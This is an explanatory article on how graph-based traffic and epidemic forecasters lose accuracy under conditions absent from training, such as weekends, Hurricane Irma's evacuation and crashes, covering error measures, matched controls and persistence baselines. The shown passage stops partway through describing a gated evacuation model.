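# How graph-based traffic forecasters fail when test conditions were absent from training

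## What does a graph-based traffic forecaster do, and when does it count as failing on a new regime?

A graph-based traffic forecaster is a neural network that predicts traffic at many places at once, using recent measurements from those places and a graph of which places are linked. Researchers developed the design for motorway sensors and have since applied it to ride-hailing demand, epidemics, electricity grids and the output of wind and solar farms. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a survey by Bahi (2026), counts traffic among the areas where such models have the clearest practical value. It also notes that the models learn from normal conditions, so they forecast recurring patterns well but handle crashes, storms and road closures poorly. Measuring how badly a given model suffers from this requires a comparison that is easy to set up wrongly.

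### From sensor readings to a forecast

Take three speed sensors on one road, numbered in the order in which cars pass them. Each reports the average speed every five minutes, which makes 288 readings a day. In the graph each sensor is a node, and edges join sensor 1 to sensor 2 and sensor 2 to sensor 3. The adjacency matrix holds the same information as a table of numbers, with a 1 where an edge joins two sensors and a 0 elsewhere:

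| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On a real network the entries often vary with distance. *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?* (2023) follows the common practice of weighting each link by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function of road distance and removing links whose weight falls below a threshold. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, mostly use a cruder rule that sets an entry to 1 if two places are within 500 metres of each other and to 0 otherwise. Some models also infer links from the training data, which gives a learned graph.

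The model receives an input window, meaning the last T readings from every sensor, and returns a forecast of the next H readings, where H is the forecast horizon. Write X(t) for the readings of all sensors at time t, and put a hat on forecasts. The task is then to find a function f for which

X̂(t+1), …, X̂(t+H) = f( X(t−T+1), …, X(t); graph )

comes close to what the sensors later report. Benchmarks commonly set both T and H to 12, so that the model forecasts an hour from an hour of history.

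Inside f, two kinds of layer alternate. A graph layer mixes each sensor's value with those of its neighbours. Suppose the speeds are now 60, 48 and 30 mph, because a queue has formed at sensor 3. The simplest graph layer takes plain averages, counting each sensor as its own neighbour. Sensor 1 gets (60 + 48)/2 = 54, sensor 2 gets (60 + 48 + 30)/3 = 46, and sensor 3 gets (48 + 30)/2 = 39. The queue at sensor 3 has lowered the value at sensor 2. That is useful, since queues grow backwards along a road and sensor 2 stands next in line. A second round of averaging would carry the queue's influence on to sensor 1. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *SIMBAD*, write one such layer as

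output = Ã X W

where Ã is the adjacency matrix after rescaling, X holds the readings and W holds weights that training adjusts. In the three-sensor example W is simply 1.

A temporal layer combines values from successive moments at the same sensor. A temporal convolution does this by multiplying the values by learned weights and adding the results. If the mixed value at sensor 2 was 56 ten minutes ago, 52 five minutes ago and 46 now, weights of 0, −1 and 2 give 2 × 46 − 52 = 40, which continues the latest fall of 6 mph for one more step. Published models apply many sets of weights in parallel, pass the results through nonlinear functions and stack several rounds of these operations. Some use a recurrent network or an attention mechanism instead of the convolution.

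Training searches for weights that give a low average error on the training data. With weights such as −1 and 2, the forecaster predicts that a slowdown under way will continue. That is probably right at half past seven on a Tuesday. Training checks whether it is right on a Sunday only if the training data contain Sundays.

### What changes when the regime changes

A regime is a set of conditions with its own recurring pattern, such as weekdays, weekends or an evacuation. The model is trained on data from the source regime and tested on a different one, the target regime. We write x for an input window and y for the traffic that follows it.

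Sometimes the relationship between x and y changes. On a weekday morning, readings of 60, 48 and 30 might mean that traffic will crawl along the whole road for an hour. On a Saturday, the same readings might come from a stalled van, with speeds returning to near 60 once it is towed. A model trained only on weekdays will forecast the hour-long crawl in both cases. In other cases, the inputs are new. During an evacuation, traffic in the outbound lanes may be at a standstill at three in the morning, a pattern absent from the training data.

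*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a benchmark from outside traffic research, defines the usual terms for distribution shift. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. Label shift is a change in p(y), the overall distribution of outcomes. In forecasting, label shift and covariate shift tend to occur together, because this hour's outcome is part of the next hour's input.

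Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Domain Differential Equations into Graph Convolutional Networks to Lower Generalization Discrepancy*, formally define the problem as a changed rule. They assume that the source and target regimes share one distribution of inputs and differ only in the "labelling function" that maps a window to the next reading. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it fits actual weekends loosely, since a Sunday morning also has fewer congested windows than a Monday morning. *TableShift* describes almost all real shifts as an unknown mixture of the three types.

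The boundary also depends on the model's inputs. If the only input is speed, the rule changes from Tuesday to Sunday. If the inputs also include the day of the week, the rule may stay the same ("on Sundays, slowdowns clear"), but "Sunday" is a value that never appeared in training. Either way, the training data contain no example of the correct answer for a Sunday, and adding more weekdays would not provide one.

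Domain generalisation means doing well on a target regime that was absent from the training data. Sun and colleagues study a strict version, in which they train a model on a single source regime and then apply it to the target "without extra training". Adaptation is easier because the model can be adjusted using some target data. A continually updated model can move from the first problem to the second within hours. Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction*, update their models this way, training on each new stretch of data and then testing on the next. During a three-day evacuation, such a model would be doing domain generalisation on the first morning and adaptation after that.

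The standard test in traffic forecasting involves neither. Researchers usually split the record in time order, using the first 60% for training, the next 20% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. PEMS04, one of the benchmarks that Lee and colleagues use, covers 307 Californian sensors over 59 days (16,992 time steps). The training part therefore covers about 35 days and includes five weekends. The test part covers nearly 12 days and must include at least one Saturday and one Sunday. Both parts contain every regime that recurs weekly, and as Wang and colleagues point out, the test period usually comes only a few weeks after the training period.

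A good score on such a split shows that a model can reproduce the regular daily and weekly traffic pattern with local corrections, and much of the score may come from that pattern. When Lee and colleagues removed previous weeks' readings from their model's input, its mean absolute error rose by 9.27% on average over four datasets. Removing the previous day's readings raised it by only 1.86%. Bahi reports that a well-built historical average, which returns the typical value for the hour and day of the week, is surprisingly hard to beat.

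*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, draws the same distinction for machine learning in general. It reserves "domain generalisation" for test conditions wholly absent from training and uses "subpopulation shift" where all the test conditions occur in training and only their proportions change. Many traffic cases fall in between. For example, a five-month record may hold two storms, so storms are present in training but make up a tiny part of it.

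### Three measures of error, and how an average hides a failure

Let yᵢ be a true value, ŷᵢ its forecast, ȳ the mean of the true values and N the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and R² are

MAE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the data, such as miles per hour. Because RMSE squares each error before averaging, one error of 20 mph counts as much as four of 10 mph. R² is the share of variation in the true values that the forecasts account for. It equals 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does only as well as always predicting the mean, and is negative for a worse one.

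Comparing R² across regimes can mislead because R² depends on the variance of the observed speeds, which changes with the regime. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 4 mph in every regime. On weekdays, when speeds have a standard deviation of 12 mph, R² is 1 − 16/144, or 0.89. On quiet Sundays, when the standard deviation is 5 mph, R² is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36, even though the RMSE is the same.

Percentage errors have a similar fault. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) reports an error of 9.67% of travel time over its whole test set and 6.45% while a blockage was active. The percentage was lower during blockages because trips took longer, even though the error in seconds was no smaller. For speed forecasts, the same error becomes a larger percentage as traffic slows, since 5 mph is 8% of 60 mph and 25% of 20 mph.

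A worse problem is that a high average can hide failures in unusual conditions. In the talk abstract *Non-recurrent events in traffic prediction*, Pereira writes that forecasting tools report very high accuracy, and may really achieve it, yet users are less satisfied than the figures would suggest. Traffic is easy to predict most of the time but extremely hard to predict during non-recurrent events, which is often when people need the prediction.

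Some invented figures show how the arithmetic produces this. A model forecasts vehicles per hour with an RMSE of 200 in 99% of hours and 1,400 in the remaining 1%. The overall figure is

√(0.99 × 200² + 0.01 × 1,400²) = √59,200 ≈ 243

A sevenfold increase in error during the rare hours raises the overall RMSE by only about a fifth, even though RMSE weights large misses more heavily than MAE does. With an MAE of 150 in ordinary hours and 1,100 in the rare ones, the overall MAE would be 159.5. The overall error can even fall while the error in rare hours grows. Suppose a new model has a lower RMSE of 150 in ordinary hours but a higher one of 1,700 in the rare hours. The overall RMSE falls from 243 to 226, so the new model ranks above the old one on the benchmark.

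Kralj and colleagues made the same point with real data. They used PeMS-BAY, a set of speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and defined a sudden event as any change of at least 20 mph within the preceding hour. They then built two artificial forecasters from the true values. The first was perfect except at sudden events, where they shifted its forecast by more than 10 mph. The second had small random errors everywhere, always under 10 mph. The first missed every event, but with an MAE of 0.09 mph and an RMSE of 0.99 mph, it looked much better than the second, which caught every event but had an MAE of 1.53 mph and an RMSE of 1.77 mph.

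These are constructed examples, and no trained model behaves like either. In a companion test, Kralj and colleagues compared two trained networks, one with road links and one without, on forecasts an hour ahead. Averaged over all points, their absolute errors differed by 0.33 mph. At sudden events, the error was 2.44 mph lower for the network with links. Those events made up only 8,188 of about 2.5 million points, or 0.3%, so they barely affected the overall average. Sudden events include the daily onset of rush hour, which is not a new regime. But averaging hides errors in any rare condition in the same way, so the error for a new regime has to be calculated from that regime's hours alone.

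### Separating missing training data from a harder task

Reporting errors on the target regime separately still does not show whether a lack of training examples caused them. *TraffiDent* (2024), a dataset that pairs traffic readings with incident records, found that every forecaster it tested did significantly better on general test data than on test data from around incidents. Lee and colleagues found that errors grow as traffic departs from the previous week's pattern. In both cases, the models may have had too few examples of such hours, but such hours could equally be harder to forecast however much data a model has.

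Three errors separate the two explanations. All come from the same model design, and the figures are again invented:

| Error | Training regime | Test regime | MAE (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Source | Source | 3 |
| B | Source | Target | 8 |
| C | Target | Target | 5 |

When conditions change, an operator sees the error rise by B − A, here 5 mph. This rise is the sum of two parts, (B − C) + (C − A). The first part, B − C, is the 3 mph lost by training on the wrong regime, since both models are tested on the same hours. The second part, C − A, is the 2 mph difference in difficulty between the regimes. A and C are matched controls because each comes from training and testing within one regime.

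Without C, B − A overstates the damage from the shift when the target regime is harder to predict, and can hide the damage entirely when it is easier. Suppose a weekday model has an error of 4 mph on weekdays (A) and 4 mph on weekends (B), while a model trained on weekends would have a weekend error of 2.5 mph (C). B − A is zero, even though the weekday model's weekend error is 1.5 mph higher than the weekend model's.

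Koh and colleagues argue for this kind of control using a model that is trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and then tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, any model will do worse there, and a comparison with its European score would wrongly attribute the effect of density to the shift. They therefore kept the test photographs fixed and varied the training data. Training on the official set gave an accuracy of 49.6%, and training on a mixture that included North American photographs gave 63.3%, a gap of 13.7 points that harder photographs cannot explain.

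Koh and colleagues used a mixture because a pure version of C needs a lot of target data. For a fair comparison, the target training set should be as large as the source training set, and they could not arrange this for any of their ten datasets. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark of shifts in time series, also prefers the mixture, arguing that training only on the target can give a score no practical model could reach and so inflate the gap. However, a model trained on the mixture must fit both regimes, so it may do somewhat worse on the target than a model trained only on the target, which would make the estimated loss correspondingly smaller.

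For traffic, the feasibility of C depends on the regime. Weekends are common enough that a researcher can train on equal numbers of weekend days and weekdays. But an evacuation lasts only a few days, and a model trained on two of them would forecast the third badly because it had too little data. B − C would then shrink or turn negative even if the source-trained model were poor. In such cases C is only a loose upper bound on the error that proper training could achieve.

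A persistence forecast helps here because it needs no training. It predicts that the next value will equal the latest one, so after a reading of 48 mph it forecasts 48 mph. Its error in the target regime is what an operator could achieve without a trained model. If a trained model's error there is 8 mph and persistence's is 6 mph, the operator would do better to use persistence. None of A, B and C can reveal this, since a source-trained and a target-trained model may both be less accurate than persistence. A historical average is a weaker check because it also comes from the source regime and becomes inaccurate along with the source-trained model.

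Persistence is accurate five minutes ahead but poor an hour ahead, and it always misses the moment when traffic breaks down because it assumes that conditions will not change. Beating it over a long horizon is therefore only a minimum requirement. A forecaster counts as failing on a new regime when B is clearly larger than C, provided the model behind C was fairly trained. The failure is severe when B is also larger than the error of persistence over the same hours and horizon.

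### How much of the error no model could remove

Even the best possible C is above zero, because traffic is partly random. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) treats this limit with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about a future value before looking at any data, and H(Y | I) the uncertainty that remains once the forecaster has the information I. Their difference is the forecastability:

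F = H(Y) − H(Y | I)

When F is near zero, the readings contain almost no information about the future, and every method ends up with about the same error. If the future value falls into one of M classes, Fano's inequality implies that any forecaster, however large its network, picks the wrong class with a probability of at least (H(Y) − F − 1) / log₂ M. With 16 equally likely speed bands, H(Y) is 4 bits and log₂ M is 4, so at least 75% of forecasts are wrong when F is zero and at least 25% when F is 2 bits.

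Measurements on real roads suggest that this floor changes with traffic conditions. *Predictability of road traffic and congestion in urban areas* (2014) computed an entropy-based upper limit on predictability for the segments of three ring roads. Traffic was highly predictable on average, and least predictable at intermediate speeds. A plausible reason is that free flow and settled jams tend to last, while traffic moving at 35 mph may be changing to either one.

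Li, Knoop and van Lint, at Delft University of Technology, trained an ensemble of graph networks to separate two kinds of uncertainty in speed forecasts: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the traffic, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a shortage of data. They found that randomness was the main limit on short-term predictability, even though rare congestion patterns did occur. If that holds generally, part of what looks like failure in unusual traffic belongs to C, and no amount of training would remove it. The finding is weaker evidence about regimes that are missing from the data altogether, because an ensemble estimates data shortage from the disagreement among its members, and members trained on the same weekdays can agree on a wrong forecast for an evacuation.

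The lowest achievable error also depends on the information the forecaster receives. Speed readings contain no trace of a crash just before it happens, so errors in the first few minutes afterwards are almost unavoidable for any model that uses only speeds. Once the queue has reached two or three sensors, the readings contain a good deal of information about the disruption, and a crash report or an evacuation order would add more. An error half an hour into the disruption is therefore much better evidence against a model than an error in the first five minutes.

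## How well does a model trained on weekdays forecast weekends?

Weekends are the easiest new regime to study because any traffic record longer than a week contains them. A researcher can train a model on the weekdays alone and test it on the weekends. Sun and colleagues did this with six graph-based forecasters on three sets of road speeds. Their results help to rank the models but reveal little about how much accuracy the models lose when the regime changes. Other tests provide some of that information, and they suggest that the loss may depend on whether a model forecasts speeds or vehicle counts.

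### Six models trained on blocks of weekday traffic

All three datasets hold readings at five-minute intervals. METR-LA covers 207 sensors in Los Angeles over 122 days, and Seattle-Loop covers 323 sensors over a year. Sun and colleagues used 281 of the 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY, over 151 days. They trained each model on weekday readings from a four-hour block of the day and repeated this for six blocks. They tested each model on single hours of the weekend. For instance, they trained one model on weekdays between 8:00 and 12:00 and used it to forecast weekend speeds between 13:00 and 14:00. Each forecast was for the next reading, five minutes ahead.

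The experiment had two settings. In the first, the researchers drew five random stretches of 12 consecutive weekdays and used each as a separate training set. With a four-hour block from each day, a set had 576 time steps, a quarter of which were used for validation. To help the models learn from so little data, the researchers added model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. MAML repeatedly trains a copy of the network on half of the data, measures the copy's error on the other half, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that error. Both halves came from weekdays, so MAML used no weekend data. In the second setting, the models trained on all available weekdays without MAML.

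STGCN, the simplest of the six models, combines graph layers on a fixed road graph with temporal convolutions. MTGNN and GTS use a learned graph. STGNCDE and MTGODE treat traffic as changing continuously in time and learn the form of the equations that describe the change. RDGCN, the researchers' own model, uses an equation from traffic research to calculate each change in speed from the differences between neighbouring sensors. The table gives each model's weekend MAE in mph, with its standard deviation.

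| Training data | Dataset | STGCN | MTGNN | GTS | STGNCDE | MTGODE | RDGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weekdays, MAML | METR-LA | 2.47 ± 0.11 | 2.41 ± 0.22 | 2.55 ± 0.48 | 3.27 ± 0.47 | 2.82 ± 0.49 | 2.39 ± 0.08 |
| 12 weekdays, MAML | PEMS-BAY | 1.03 ± 0.19 | 0.91 ± 0.21 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| 12 weekdays, MAML | Seattle-Loop | 2.20 ± 0.08 | 2.23 ± 0.24 | 2.34 ± 0.15 | 3.20 ± 0.07 | 3.17 ± 0.05 | 2.16 ± 0.05 |
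| All weekdays | METR-LA | 2.57 ± 0.68 | 3.11 ± 0.48 | 3.44 ± 0.47 | 2.77 ± 0.35 | 2.31 ± 0.43 | 2.38 ± 0.13 |
| All weekdays | PEMS-BAY | 1.38 ± 0.06 (?) | 1.85 ± 0.38 (?) | 2.08 ± 0.51 (?) | 0.83 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| All weekdays | Seattle-Loop | 2.90 ± 0.10 | 2.81 ± 0.65 | 3.11 ± 0.11 | 3.32 ± 0.07 | 3.21 ± 0.05 | 2.18 ± 0.06 |

Question marks mark three figures that are probably wrong. RMSE cannot be smaller than the MAE of the same forecasts, and the two are equal only when every error is the same size. Yet in these PEMS-BAY results, the published RMSE for STGCN is 1.37, which is below its MAE, and the published RMSEs for MTGNN and GTS equal their MAEs. Someone may have entered RMSE values in the MAE columns, in which case the true MAEs were lower.

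RDGCN has the lowest error in four of the six rows and the second lowest in the other two. STGNCDE beats it on PEMS-BAY with 12 weekdays (0.77 against 0.83), and MTGODE beats it on METR-LA with all weekdays (2.31 against 2.38). With 12 weekdays, RDGCN's lead is tiny on both METR-LA (0.02 mph over MTGNN) and Seattle-Loop (0.04 mph over STGCN). Its only large lead is on Seattle-Loop with all weekdays, where its error is 22% below the next best.

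RDGCN stands out more for its consistency. When trained on 12 weekdays, STGNCDE is the best model on PEMS-BAY but the worst on the other two datasets, and no other rival stays near the top throughout. RDGCN's standard deviation also never exceeds 0.13 mph, while STGCN's reaches 0.68 mph. These standard deviations are calculated across different training blocks and test hours, so they show how much a model's performance varies with conditions and are not margins of error for its average.

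On Seattle-Loop, all five rival models had a higher weekend error after training on every weekday than after training on 12, and STGCN's rose from 2.20 to 2.90. The extra weekdays may have made the networks more specialised in weekday traffic, but the runs on every weekday also dropped MAML, and the loss of its starting weights could equally explain the rise. A separate test on METR-LA varied the number of training weekdays from 20% of the total to all of them. STGNCDE and MTGODE did better on weekends with more weekdays, though MTGODE's morning results were best at about 60 days. RDGCN's error hardly changed.

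### The comparisons the study lacks

Every figure in the table is a weekday-trained model's error on weekends (error B, as defined earlier). Neither the paper nor its journal version, *On the generalization discrepancy of spatiotemporal dynamics-informed graph convolutional networks* (2024), reports the same models' errors on weekdays (A) or the errors of models trained on weekends (C). METR-LA's 122 days include 35 weekend days, which is enough for a matched control that trains each model on 12 of them and tests it on the rest.

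The omission is awkward because Sun and colleagues set out to show robustness, which they define through the difference between a model's error on the source regime and its error on the target regime. That difference is B − A, but they report only B. A low weekend error could mean that RDGCN loses little accuracy when the regime changes, or that it is good at five-minute forecasts on any day of the week.

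The design also changes the hour along with the type of day, as when a model trained on weekday mornings forecasts Sunday afternoons. If the tests span all 24 hours, each test hour falls inside only one of the six training blocks, so five-sixths of the pairings of training block and test hour involve both changes. Data from between midnight and 4:00 contain hardly any queues, so a model trained on them would probably struggle at 17:00 on a Tuesday too. *On the generalization discrepancy of spatiotemporal dynamics-informed graph convolutional networks* uses a change of hour to illustrate a mismatch between regimes, with training data from the morning rush hour and test data from midnight. For the model trained on weekday mornings, a test on weekday afternoons would have isolated the effect of the hour, and a test on weekend mornings the effect of the weekend.

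In the 12-weekday setting, a shortage of training data could also explain the weekend errors. On METR-LA, the 576 time steps used for training contain about 119,000 speed readings, while GTS has 38 million adjustable weights and RDGCN has 872. A network as large as GTS might also forecast other weekdays badly when trained on so little data.

Sun and colleagues say RDGCN sometimes fails to perform best because weekdays and weekends can differ little, for example when a training weekday is a holiday. Holidays can explain only a small part of this. METR-LA covers March to June 2012, which includes one federal holiday on a weekday, Memorial Day. In the full year of Seattle data, about 4% of weekdays are federal holidays. A holiday could matter more in a stretch of 12 weekdays, but the researchers did not test holidays separately.

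Copies of each model were trained on different blocks of data but tested on the same weekend traffic, so differences between their errors must come mainly from the training data. Koh and colleagues held their test photographs fixed for the same reason. The other models' weekend errors varied considerably with the training block, while RDGCN's stayed nearly constant. This is fair evidence that RDGCN depends less than the others on which hours it trained on. How much accuracy any of the six models loses in moving from weekdays to weekends remains unknown.

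### Weekends are often easier to predict

Both versions of the study also lack a persistence forecast, which is hard to beat at a horizon of only five minutes. *ST-GFM* (Bohra and Vijay, 2026) allows a rough check because it reports scores for persistence and a historical average on two of the same datasets.

| Dataset | Forecast | MAE, full test set (mph) | MAE, weekends (mph) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
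| METR-LA | Persistence, 15 minutes ahead | 3.557 | 3.337 | −6.2% |
| METR-LA | Persistence, 60 minutes ahead | 5.145 | 5.073 | −1.4% |
| METR-LA | Historical average, 60 minutes ahead | 4.193 | 3.494 | −16.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Persistence, 15 minutes ahead | 1.301 | 0.887 | −31.8% |
| PEMS-BAY | Persistence, 60 minutes ahead | 2.173 | 1.169 | −46.2% |
| PEMS-BAY | Historical average, 60 minutes ahead | 2.630 | 1.697 | −35.5% |

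On PEMS-BAY weekends, persistence had an error of 0.887 mph at 15 minutes ahead. Three of the networks in the weekday experiment had larger errors at just five minutes ahead, even with MAML: MTGNN (0.91), GTS (0.96) and STGCN (1.03). Persistence becomes more accurate as the horizon shrinks, so it would probably have beaten all three at five minutes. It may also have beaten the other models, whose errors were between 0.77 and 0.86. The comparison is rough because Bohra and Vijay used all 325 sensors and only the weekends in the last fifth of the record. If it holds, an operator would have forecast those weekends better with persistence than with some of these networks. RDGCN's advantage may then come largely from its form, which adds a correction to the latest speed.

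The table also shows that PEMS-BAY weekends are much easier to forecast than the full record. On METR-LA weekends, persistence hardly improves, but the historical average, which draws on earlier weekends, improves by a sixth. Los Angeles weekends thus seem to be predictable in large part because they follow their own regular pattern, which a model trained only on weekdays has had no chance to learn.

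A graph network trained on all days forecasts weekends more accurately than weekdays. Bohra and Vijay found that their own model's error an hour ahead was 3.112 mph on the full METR-LA test set and 2.581 mph on weekends. Because the full set includes weekends, the weekday error is higher than 3.112 mph, and the weekend error is roughly a fifth below it. They also found that short-term fluctuations in speed departed most from the training average in weekday peak hours, when queues form and clear, and least on weekends.

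*Unified Data Management and Comprehensive Performance Evaluation for Urban Spatial-Temporal Prediction* (2023), a benchmark of urban forecasting models, also found lower percentage errors on weekends for METR-LA and a second Californian speed dataset, which it attributes to less variable speeds. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* (2026), a linear regression had a lower error on weekends in each of three periods around the COVID-19 pandemic. In one period, its normalised RMSE was 0.0084 on weekends and 0.0201 on weekdays.

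In one small experiment that measured all three errors, weekends seem to have been easier to forecast, which hid the loss from training on weekdays. *Modeling Traffic Congestion in Developing Countries using Google Maps Data* (2020) tests two simple methods, a historical average and ARIMA, which extrapolates a series from its own recent values and errors. The researchers trained each method separately on weekdays and on weekends, then tested each version on both. Weekday-trained versions did poorly on weekdays (A) and better on weekends (B), while weekend-trained versions did best of all on weekends (C). An operator using a weekday-trained version would have seen the error fall at the weekend, even though training on weekends would have lowered it further. Neither method uses a graph, so the size of the effect does not carry over to graph networks, but the weekday experiment on METR-LA and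 PEMS-BAY could hide a loss in the same way.

Sun and colleagues used weekends as a substitute for disasters, for which data are hard to obtain. But weekend traffic is quieter and more regular than weekday traffic, which makes it a milder test than an evacuation and limits what the results can show about emergencies.

### A larger loss when the model forecasts vehicle counts

The clearest weekend failure comes from a test with vehicle counts. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) compared weekend and weekday errors from the same test period, including all hours of the day in both sets so that they did not differ in time of day. They mainly studied Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two general-purpose forecasters trained on large collections of time series, and used them without further training. The data were METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and LargeST-SD, which holds vehicle counts taken every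 15 minutes from 716 sensors in the San Diego area.

On LargeST-SD, weekend error was up to 29% higher than weekday error. Bishi and colleagues tested six changes of time, from weekdays to weekends and from peak to off-peak hours on each dataset, and this was the only failure. The weekend MAE was 23.82 vehicles per 15 minutes for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2. Graph networks trained on the standard split of the same data, which includes weekends, had lower errors. Test-time adaptation, which updates a forecaster from incoming readings during use, did not fix the weekend failure.

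Comparing the distributions of weekday and weekend readings would not have predicted the rise in error. Bishi and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of readings before and after each change. On LargeST-SD, weekends were closer to weekdays than off-peak hours were to peak hours, or than one group of sensors was to the others. The measure ignores the order of the readings, so it barely changes when similar counts occur at different times of day. Chronos-2 and TimesFM rescale each input window by its own mean and standard deviation. If weekend traffic were half of weekday traffic at every hour, their forecasts would also halve and their percentage error would stay the same. The 29% rise therefore probably reflects a change in the daily traffic pattern, such as a missing morning peak.

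The length of the input may have made matters worse. Each model received 512 readings per sensor, which cover five days and eight hours on LargeST-SD. A forecast made at 8:00 on a Saturday therefore uses data from Monday to Friday and the first hours of Saturday, but none from an earlier weekend. The input is even shorter on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, at under two days, yet weekends caused no such failure. A plausible reason is that those datasets record speeds, whereas LargeST-SD records vehicle counts. Speeds on a quiet Saturday stay close to those of a quiet weekday hour, while counts follow demand all day. The datasets also differ in location and forecast horizon (an hour for the speeds, three hours for the counts), so this explanation needs a test that holds both fixed.

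The 29% is also how much higher B is than A in models trained on data from many sources, so it does not isolate the effect of missing training data.

### Influenza forecasts for unseen seasons

Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on influenza-like illness, with seasons in place of days. They used weekly case numbers from 47 Japanese prefectures over 347 weeks and from 49 US states over 834 weeks. They trained models on winter and summer and tested them on spring and autumn. They compared two existing graph-based forecasters, ColaGNN and EpiGNN, with their own SIRGCN, which has a standard epidemic equation built in. The errors below are in cases.

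| Measure | Region | ColaGNN | EpiGNN | SIRGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Japan | 356 ± 21 | 466 ± 24 | 342 ± 22 |
| MAE | United States | 46 ± 3 | 66 ± 6 | 41 ± 4 |
| RMSE | Japan | 901 ± 53 | 922 ± 69 | 863 ± 44 |
| RMSE | United States | 130 ± 12 | 178 ± 16 | 121 ± 10 |

SIRGCN's MAE is 27% below EpiGNN's in Japan and 38% below it in the United States. It is only 4% and 11% below ColaGNN's, and Sun and colleagues concede that SIRGCN does not significantly outperform that model. But SIRGCN uses much less input, taking the latest week's cases and running estimates of how many people are still susceptible or have recovered, while the competing models use 20 weeks of case numbers.

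The rival models' errors cluster where we would expect, given the seasons missing from training. Cases tend to rise in winter and fall in spring, so a model trained without spring data has fewer declines to learn from. EpiGNN forecast poorly when cases were falling or close to zero. In the US data for May 2014, EpiGNN and ColaGNN failed around a peak that SIRGCN predicted well.

As with traffic, the researchers report no model trained on spring and autumn and no persistence forecast, so the table ranks three models without showing how much accuracy they lost to the change of season. A season also lasts only about 13 weeks, so if the 20 weeks of input are consecutive, a forecast for early January uses data from the whole of the preceding autumn. ColaGNN and EpiGNN would then have received autumn case numbers many times during training as inputs, though never as the values to forecast, which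 would make this an easier test than a season wholly absent from the record.

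## How large are the errors in a hurricane evacuation or after a crash?

During the evacuation for Hurricane Irma, a graph-based forecaster trained on ordinary traffic had an RMSE more than six times as high as on ordinary days. A similar model's RMSE tripled during Hurricane Ian. The University of Central Florida research group that reported both results has since trained a model on eleven hurricanes and tested it on a twelfth, with much smaller errors. Crashes also raised errors by about a third in some tests and more than doubled them in others. But most traffic records contain crashes, so those tests rarely involve conditions wholly absent from training.

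### Hurricane Irma

Before Hurricane Irma reached Florida in September 2017, authorities ordered about 6.5 million residents to leave. Only two interstate highways, I-75 and I-95, lead north from Florida into Georgia. *A Deep Learning Approach for Network-wide Dynamic Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuation* (Rahman and Hasan, 2022) uses hourly vehicle counts from 806 detectors on I-75, I-95, I-4 and Florida's Turnpike. The data cover 2,148 hours of ordinary traffic from May to August 2017 and 120 hours of the evacuation.

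The network receives six hours of readings and forecasts the next six. The weight of each link in its graph depends on the current travel time between two detectors, so the weights change as roads become congested. The graph layer passes its output to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that retains information from earlier readings.

On ordinary days the network had an RMSE of 226.84 vehicles an hour and an R² of 0.98, and it beat three simpler networks. During the evacuation its RMSE rose to 1,440.99, its R² fell to 0.21, and its MAE rose from 134 to 1,010 vehicles an hour.

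The two R² values are probably comparable, because the published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 1,600 vehicles an hour both on ordinary days and in the evacuation. The network's evacuation forecasts were bad, with an RMSE only 11% lower than the figure of about 1,620 it would have got by always forecasting the evacuation's mean flow.

Summer traffic contains little that resembles the evacuation before Hurricane Irma. Evacuation traffic has no regular morning and evening peaks, and roads can run near capacity for many hours. Demand also moved across the state as the forecast changed. Until 7 September, meteorologists expected Irma to strike the east coast. The projected path then shifted west, and people in Naples, Tampa and other western cities left late.

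Rahman and Hasan report no persistence forecast, which might have beaten the network for the first hour or two.

### What retraining on the evacuation recovered

The researchers then adjusted the model with data from the evacuation itself. They kept the network trained on ordinary traffic and added a part that estimates evacuation demand. Its inputs are the time of day, the hours left before landfall, each detector's distance from the nearest evacuation zone, and the number of people under evacuation orders. The model uses the number from 18 hours earlier because people do not leave as soon as they are ordered to.

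A gate controls how much of the ordinary forecast the new model keeps. Write p for the ordinary network's forecast, d for the demand inputs and h for the output of a second LSTM that processes those inputs. Then

g = σ(W d + b)

new forecast = g × p + tanh(h)

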